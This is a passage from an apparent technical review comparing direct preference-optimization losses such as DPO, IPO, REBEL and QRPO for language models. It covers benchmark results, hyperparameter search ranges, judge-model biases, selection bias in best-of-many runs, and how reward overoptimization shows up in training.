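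The squared loss also did worse than the soft-label loss when Sun and colleagues sampled new responses throughout training. For the 70B model, the win rate on similar prompts was 85.7% with the soft-label loss and 78.5% with the squared loss, though each figure comes from one run. For the 8B model, the win rates were 78.6% and 77.9%. In the learning curves, KL rose faster and reward rose more slowly under the squared loss, and the squared-loss run collapsed partway through. With fresh samples, this squared loss has the same gradient as RLOO, so in this setting it provides no more protection than ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

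These tests used the same score for training and for the final measure of quality, so they measured optimization without an imperfect proxy. The researchers then trained a separate reward model on the preference pairs and optimized against it. The reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. The quality of the reward model mattered far more than the shape of the loss. Under either loss, the 8B models now beat the starting model only 57% to 59% of the time, and the 70B models 52% to 54%.

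The same distinction may explain why further rounds helped here but not in REBEL's Llama 3 experiment. With the soft-label loss and a new reference policy in each round, the 70B model's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts rose from 85.5% after one round to 93.8% after three, as judged by the reward model that had guided training. REBEL evaluated its later rounds with judges other than ArmoRM, and the results were mixed.

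### Equal tuning and separate targets

Matrenok and colleagues gave DPO, REBEL, SimPO and their own method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the same tuning budget of 225 trained models each. They ran REBEL with a fixed reference policy, which amounts to one long round. ArmoRM scored the responses for REBEL and ranked the pairs for DPO and SimPO. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for each method's best model.

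| Starting model and dataset | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 46.3% | 49.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 39.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

REBEL matched DPO in one setting and did worse in three, despite its more detailed training signal. On Mistral with UltraFeedback, the two had almost identical ArmoRM scores after a correction for length, but REBEL's win rate was 7 points lower, the reverse of the pattern in the 2.8B summarization result. On LeetCode problems, REBEL's solutions passed 26.1% of tests on average and DPO's passed 30.2%, even though programming should suit REBEL better because the share of tests passed is a naturally graded reward.

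QRPO is also a squared loss on graded rewards, but it sets a target for each response instead of each pair. It first converts a response's reward into a quantile q, the share of the reference policy's own responses that score no higher. Quantiles of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normalizing sum that DPO and REBEL have to cancel becomes a simple expression, Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1). The loss for a response is

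(q − β log Z − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so the target probability is higher than the reference policy's only for responses that beat 77% of the reference policy's responses. The target log-ratio ranges from −7.7 nats for the worst possible response to 2.3 for the best, so unlike in REBEL, an extreme reward score cannot create an extreme target. Once both responses in a pair are below their targets, lowering their probabilities further also raises the loss. In one run at β = 0.1, the average log-ratio of preferred responses fell at first and then became positive, while that of rejected responses stayed negative. The bound still depends on β. At β = 0.003, which the researchers used for weak regularization, two responses' targets can differ by 333 nats.

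QRPO's results show that a squared loss can compete with DPO, but they do not isolate the reason, because the method also changes the reward scale, uses absolute instead of relative scores, and anchors each response.

For the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, the implicit reward rose with answer length under DPO and SimPO but showed little such trend under REBEL and QRPO. The researchers suggest that ArmoRM's scores, which its developers designed to counteract length bias, lose this property when DPO and SimPO reduce them to binary preferences. If so, the protection against length bias comes from both the reward model and the use of its scores. A squared loss fitted to a length-biased reward model would copy the bias.

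A weak correlation also does not guarantee short answers. On the same data, QRPO's raw win rate was 5.9 points above its length-controlled win rate, close to DPO's difference of 6.0. REBEL's raw win rate was 0.8 points below its length-controlled rate. On UltraFeedback, the raw win rate of QRPO's Llama model was 15.8 points above the length-controlled rate, which suggests that longer answers accounted for much of its raw win rate.

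### Rating gaps in newer losses

Methods from 2026 add graded information to the logistic loss. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses annotators' judgments of how strongly they prefer a response. It subtracts from βρ an amount that grows with this strength, divides the difference by a learned scale for each prompt, and then applies the logistic loss. A stronger preference therefore requires a wider margin, but the loss still has no finite target. The best version also averages log-ratios over tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a reward model scored this version's answers higher than DPO's in 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, and its answers were shorter on average. This version also changes how length and uncertainty are treated, so the gain cannot be attributed to graded labels alone.

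*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* puts the same rating gaps into both kinds of loss. Its logistic version, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the gap from βρ. Its squared version, RIPO, has a target of

1/(2β) + Δr/β₁

This is IPO's target plus a term for the rating gap Δr, where a smaller β₁ means more confidence in the ratings. Across three starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the best average win rate on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. It beat DPO and IPO, which use only the ranking, as well as Fisch and colleagues' squared-loss reward distillation. RIPO did worse than RDPO but performed well in some other experiments.

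The second-best method, ML-RDPO, adds the squared error between βρ and the rating gap to the ordinary DPO loss. The combined loss is smallest at a finite βρ. For example, if both terms have equal weight, with the squared error halved, and the rating gap is 1, the minimum is at βρ ≈ 1.2. The logistic term pushes βρ slightly above the rating gap, and the squared term keeps it from growing further.

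## Benchmark comparisons with tuned settings

In the study that searched most widely for each loss's best settings, IPO and DPO score about the same on benchmarks. In other studies, DPO scores a few points higher or IPO scores much higher. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the β values tried, the scaling of the log-ratios and the source of the responses. All these scores are for the best model that each loss produced, so they provide little information about what happens when training continues past its best point.

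### The widest search

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses on chat, mathematics and Reddit summaries. For chat, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 208,000 conversations, then trained them for one epoch on 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. For each model, they ran DPO and IPO with six values of β and three learning rates, making 18 runs per loss.

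The mathematics test needed no judge because a program can check the final answer. For this test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions, with 24 combinations of settings for DPO and 28 for IPO. The mathematics scores below are averages over six sets of problems. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the model Kimi K2.5 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

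| Model and benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 5.0% | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Arena-Hard | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MT-Bench | 3.33 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 10.3% | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 2.6% | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 4.14 | 5.31 | 5.22 |
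| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 22.2% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 24.0% | 32.8% | 32.3% |

IPO's largest lead over DPO is 1.4 points, on AlpacaEval with the 8B model. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the lead may be noise, and DPO did slightly better on MT-Bench with the same models. The differences are also small when the three best runs for each loss are averaged. IPO averages 27.1% and DPO 26.2% at 8B, and both average 11.2% at 3B.

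DPO's half-point lead on mathematics at 14B is more than twice its standard error across four random seeds. But the base models, which had no further training, also vary across these seeds, so the seeds must control how the models sample their answers. The standard error therefore doesn't measure how much a second training run would change the result.

### Why the tuned losses come out so close

The search may have removed most of the difference between the losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that the gradients of IPO and DPO converge to the same direction as β approaches zero. Both losses are nearly linear in the margin at small β, as in the generalized-loss experiment.

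The best chat settings were close to this limit. For the 8B model, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO, which gives IPO a target margin of 500 nats. At a margin of 50 nats, IPO's slope is still 90% of its initial size and DPO's is 93%, so the two runs made nearly the same updates. Training never approached IPO's target, so a tie between the runs is little evidence of how a finite target affects the results.

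The 7B mathematics model is a better test because training could plausibly reach IPO's target margin. The best β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 for IPO, which puts that target at only 10 nats. At that margin, the slope of IPO's loss is zero, while the slope of DPO's loss is still 54% of its initial size. The two methods nevertheless scored almost equally, so IPO's target brought no visible gain. The paper does not report the margins, however, so few pairs may have reached 10 nats.

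### Comparing responses or scoring them separately

Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO or IPO, depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each response. The 8B models trained with the four pairwise losses scored between 26.8% and 28.3% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and those trained with the four pointwise losses scored between 20.8% and 23.2%. The pairwise losses led by an average of 5.1 points at 8B but only half a point at 3B.

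The researchers tested this grouping by dividing the eight losses into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. No other division gave as large a lead at 8B, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. The two groups separate cleanly in this experiment, but the test can't show which of their properties is responsible, since the losses also differ in other respects.

The proposed explanation is that a pointwise loss pushes the model to use capacity on removing differences between prompts, which leaves less for ranking. Some prompts may have two responses that both score highly, and others two that both score poorly. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, so a model trained with that loss can ignore these differences.

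A small simulation supports this account. The researchers trained networks with one to eight hidden units on 2,000 artificial pairs, after adding 0.9 to both scores for half of the prompts. Averaged over 1,000 runs, networks with about three hidden units ranked pairs more accurately when trained with the pairwise losses than with the other losses. The gap disappeared with more than four hidden units, which were enough to handle both tasks. Without the added bias, all the losses produced equal accuracy.

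Because the loss is also unchanged by a common shift, both responses in a pair can lose probability, which Cal-DPO's separate targets were meant to prevent. In this comparison, tuned Cal-DPO, which the paper counts as pointwise, scored 23.2% on AlpacaEval at 8B, 3.6 points below DPO. Xiao and colleagues had found it better than both DPO and IPO. The models, data and judges differed, so neither result refutes the other, but a ranking from one setup may not hold in another.

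### Earlier results in DPO's favor

Meng and colleagues' SimPO experiments are the main evidence favoring DPO over IPO. In their four original settings, DPO led IPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 3.3 to 6.5 points. The gaps were smaller on Arena-Hard, where DPO led by 2.9 points with Mistral 7B Base, 0.1 with Mistral 7B Instruct and 2.1 with Llama 3 8B Instruct, but IPO led by 1.9 with Llama 3 8B Base.

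The settings were tuned for each loss, but the range searched suited DPO better. The smallest τ tried for IPO was 0.01, which gives a target of 50 nats. The smallest β for DPO was also 0.01, but near the starting point DPO then behaves like a squared loss with its minimum at 2/β, or 200 nats. The weakest regularization tried for DPO was therefore a quarter as strong as the weakest tried for IPO. In the later, wider search, also on UltraFeedback, IPO did best with a target of 500 nats for both Llama models and for Mistral 7B. The restricted range could explain much of DPO's lead, although the two sets of experiments also used different versions of Llama and, for the Instruct models, different responses.

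Hugging Face published an earlier comparison in January 2024 of DPO, IPO and KTO, a method designed to learn from single responses marked as good or bad. According to the documentation, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, the company trained one model on UltraFeedback and another on data from OpenOrca. It kept the learning rate fixed and tried ten values of β for each loss (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1). It scored all 60 runs with MT-Bench.

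IPO did poorly in Hugging Face's first results. After consulting IPO's designers, Hugging Face concluded that its software should average the log-likelihoods over the tokens of a response instead of summing them. It corrected the code and repeated the experiments. IPO then performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO on preference pairs.

This correction greatly changed the strength of the regularization. With sums, nine of the ten β values gave IPO a target of 5 nats or less for a whole response. With averages, the same values set a target per token, which was almost certainly out of reach, as in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment. IPO caught up with DPO only after the correction. This fits the later searches, in which distant targets mostly worked best for IPO, and gives weak support to the idea that a close target improves a model.

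Small differences in MT-Bench scores also call for caution. The Interconnects newsletter article *RLHF progress* discusses a similar search by the developers of Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO, and notes that many people would attribute score differences of that size to noise.

### An advantage for IPO with fresh samples

The strongest result for IPO comes from Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. They trained online, meaning that the model wrote two new responses to each prompt throughout training. A preference model with 3 billion parameters then estimated the probability p that the first response was better. The loss for the pair was

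p · L(y, y′) + (1 − p) · L(y′, y)

where L is the IPO or DPO loss with its first argument as the preferred response. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters that summarized news articles, and PaLM 2 judged the summaries.

For each loss, Calandriello and colleagues tried five values of τ from 0.1 to 10 and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 30,000. They chose the best checkpoint by comparing each with a fixed model trained by reinforcement learning. Then they repeated the training with three random seeds and compared every IPO model with every DPO model on 2,000 prompts they had not used to choose the checkpoints. IPO's summaries won 60.8% of the time, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The nine comparisons had a standard deviation of 3.8 points but involved only three independent runs per loss, so the standard error is roughly 2 points, much smaller than IPO's 10.8-point lead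 over 50%.

But both losses had finite targets in this experiment. Because the preference model supplies probabilities p, DPO's loss has its minimum at a margin of log(p/(1 − p))/τ. IPO's minimum is at (2p − 1)/(2τ). The best τ was 5 for DPO and 1 for IPO, which gives similar optimal margins over most of the range of p.

| Probability that the first response is better | IPO, τ = 1: optimal margin | DPO, τ = 5: optimal margin |
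|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |

The targets differ substantially only when the preference model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1. IPO may have benefited because these extreme probabilities influence it less, but the experiment does not isolate that effect.

If the margins were totals for whole responses, the best policy at τ = 1 could change the odds between any two responses by a factor of at most e (about 2.7), so it would barely differ from the supervised model it started from. Yet PaLM 2 rated IPO's summaries above those of the reinforcement learning model 79.1% of the time. The reported τ may therefore apply to log-ratios on some other scale, such as averages over tokens, as in Hugging Face's correction.

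When Calandriello and colleagues varied τ, IPO and DPO behaved similarly at small values, but IPO's score fell much faster at large ones. Online training did better than offline training under both losses, though the researchers note that their setup favors online training because the starting model could already write good summaries.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, which used fresh samples and larger models, a squared loss instead did worse than a soft-label logistic loss. The squared loss's targets came from reward differences, which can be extreme, whereas IPO's optimal margin cannot exceed 1/(2τ). Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of target matters more than the squared shape of the loss, but neither varied one while holding the other fixed.

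### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the main offline comparisons and the online one. Percentages are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the opponents and tasks differ.

| Study | Models and data | Judge | Settings tried | Training seeds | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 Turbo | 18 per loss | 1 | 28.2% | 26.8% |
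| Gorbatovski and colleagues, summaries | Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit | GPT-4o | 18 per loss | 1 | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5 14B, worked solutions | None | 28 for IPO, 24 for DPO | 1 | 32.3% | 32.8% |
| Meng and colleagues | Four Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models, UltraFeedback prompts | GPT-4 Turbo | 4 values of τ, 3 of β, several learning rates | 1 | 11.8% to 35.6% | 15.1% to 40.3% |
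| Hugging Face, corrected | Two 7B models, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca | GPT-4 | 10 values of β, one learning rate | 1 | about equal | about equal |
| Calandriello and colleagues, online | T5 770M, news summaries | PaLM 2 | 5 values of τ, 15 checkpoints each | 3 | 60.8% against DPO | 39.2% against IPO |

Only the online study repeated its training runs. The 14B mathematics model is the largest in the table, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

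### What distorts the rankings

The most obvious way to distort a comparison is to use the same β for every loss, since a given β regularizes IPO more strongly than DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on two other methods, ORPO and ASFT, which score a response by its odds instead of comparing it with a reference policy. Neither method originally had a β, and adding and tuning one raised the win rate on Reddit summaries by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. After tuning, the DPO and IPO scores on the same task differ by 0.2 points.

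Tuning each loss separately solves this problem only if the search range is wide enough. Even in the widest search, some of the best settings were at the edge of the range. The best learning rate for the 8B chat model was the highest tested under both losses, and the best for the 14B mathematics model was the lowest tested. A wider search might raise the score under either loss.

Averaging over tokens has a similar effect to changing β, but it is easier to overlook because it may appear only in the code. Its description can also change between versions of a paper. An early version of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* describes averaging for all methods, while the current version limits it to methods that originally used it. The Llama scores for DPO and IPO are the same in both versions. The current description is more plausible, since a best β of 0.003 to 0.05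 for DPO would mean extremely weak regularization if the log-ratios were averaged.

Supervised fine-tuning can change scores more than the choice between DPO and IPO does. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO after supervised fine-tuning on different datasets. It scored 23.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval after fine-tuning on data from UltraFeedback and 26.8% after fine-tuning on the larger conversation dataset, though the tuning also differed somewhat. In another test, using 5% of the conversation dataset instead of 3% (about 10,400 examples instead of 6,200) more than doubled the final score. Using 10% worked nearly as well as using all of it. A published IPO score is therefore hard to compare with a DPO score from another paper, even if both papers use the same base model and preference data.

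Judge models have biases, including a well-known one toward long answers. Scores can also mislead when the judge resembles the labeler. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval, so a model can raise its AlpacaEval score by learning to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly, whether or not people prefer them. Interconnects observes that further DPO training on UltraFeedback keeps raising scores on benchmarks like AlpacaEval. With such a judge, overoptimization could continue for some time before the score reflected any harm. The mathematics results avoid this problem, but they cover a task where a correct answer is easy to define.

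### Choosing the best of many runs

The best score in a search is partly luck. Suppose 18 runs are equally good and each score has an independent error of 0.8 points. The highest score will exceed the true value by about 1.5 points on average, which is as large as IPO's lead on AlpacaEval at 8B. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all the runs answer the same prompts and so share some of the error. It also largely cancels when both losses have the same number of runs. But a loss has an advantage if it has many more settings to choose from, and so does a new method if its designers tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

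Calandriello and colleagues avoided this bias by selecting on one set of prompts, retraining with new seeds and evaluating on another set. The scores reported from the 18-run search are the highest in that search, so they still have it. Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged the top three runs, which shows whether a result depends on one lucky run but doesn't remove the bias, because those runs were also chosen for their scores.

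### Peak scores and the decline that follows

Even an unbiased best score is the wrong measure of overoptimization. Using a judge to select the best checkpoint is a form of early stopping, so it discards the later part of training, where the two losses might differ.

A table of best scores from Pipano and colleagues' comparison of DPO with SquaredPO would put DPO slightly ahead, but it would not show that DPO's win rate collapsed over four epochs while SquaredPO's did not. Agarwal and colleagues saw a similar contrast between DPO and IPO, although their IPO run had stronger regularization.

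Searching over β can also hide overoptimization. Suppose researchers train every run for one epoch and evaluate only the final model. A run with weak regularization may peak a quarter of the way through the epoch and then get worse. Its final score will be low, so the researchers will choose a β whose run peaks nearer the end. The chosen run may show no overoptimization under either loss, even if runs with other values of β did.

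The length of training can also favor one setting over another. In the online experiment, IPO took longer to reach its best performance with stronger regularization. A short run would therefore make strong regularization look worse than it is, while a long run would make weak regularization look worse than it is if quality had begun to fall.

To compare the declines, researchers would have to train models with both losses well past their peaks and report the drop from the peak to the end. They would also need to match the runs on KL divergence or peak quality, since quality can't fall far in a run that stays near its starting point. Sampling noise can create a false decline. With 2,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.1 points. If quality stays constant over 15 checkpoints and their errors are independent, the highest score will exceed the last one by about 2 points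 on average. Choosing the peak checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring the drop on another removes this false decline.
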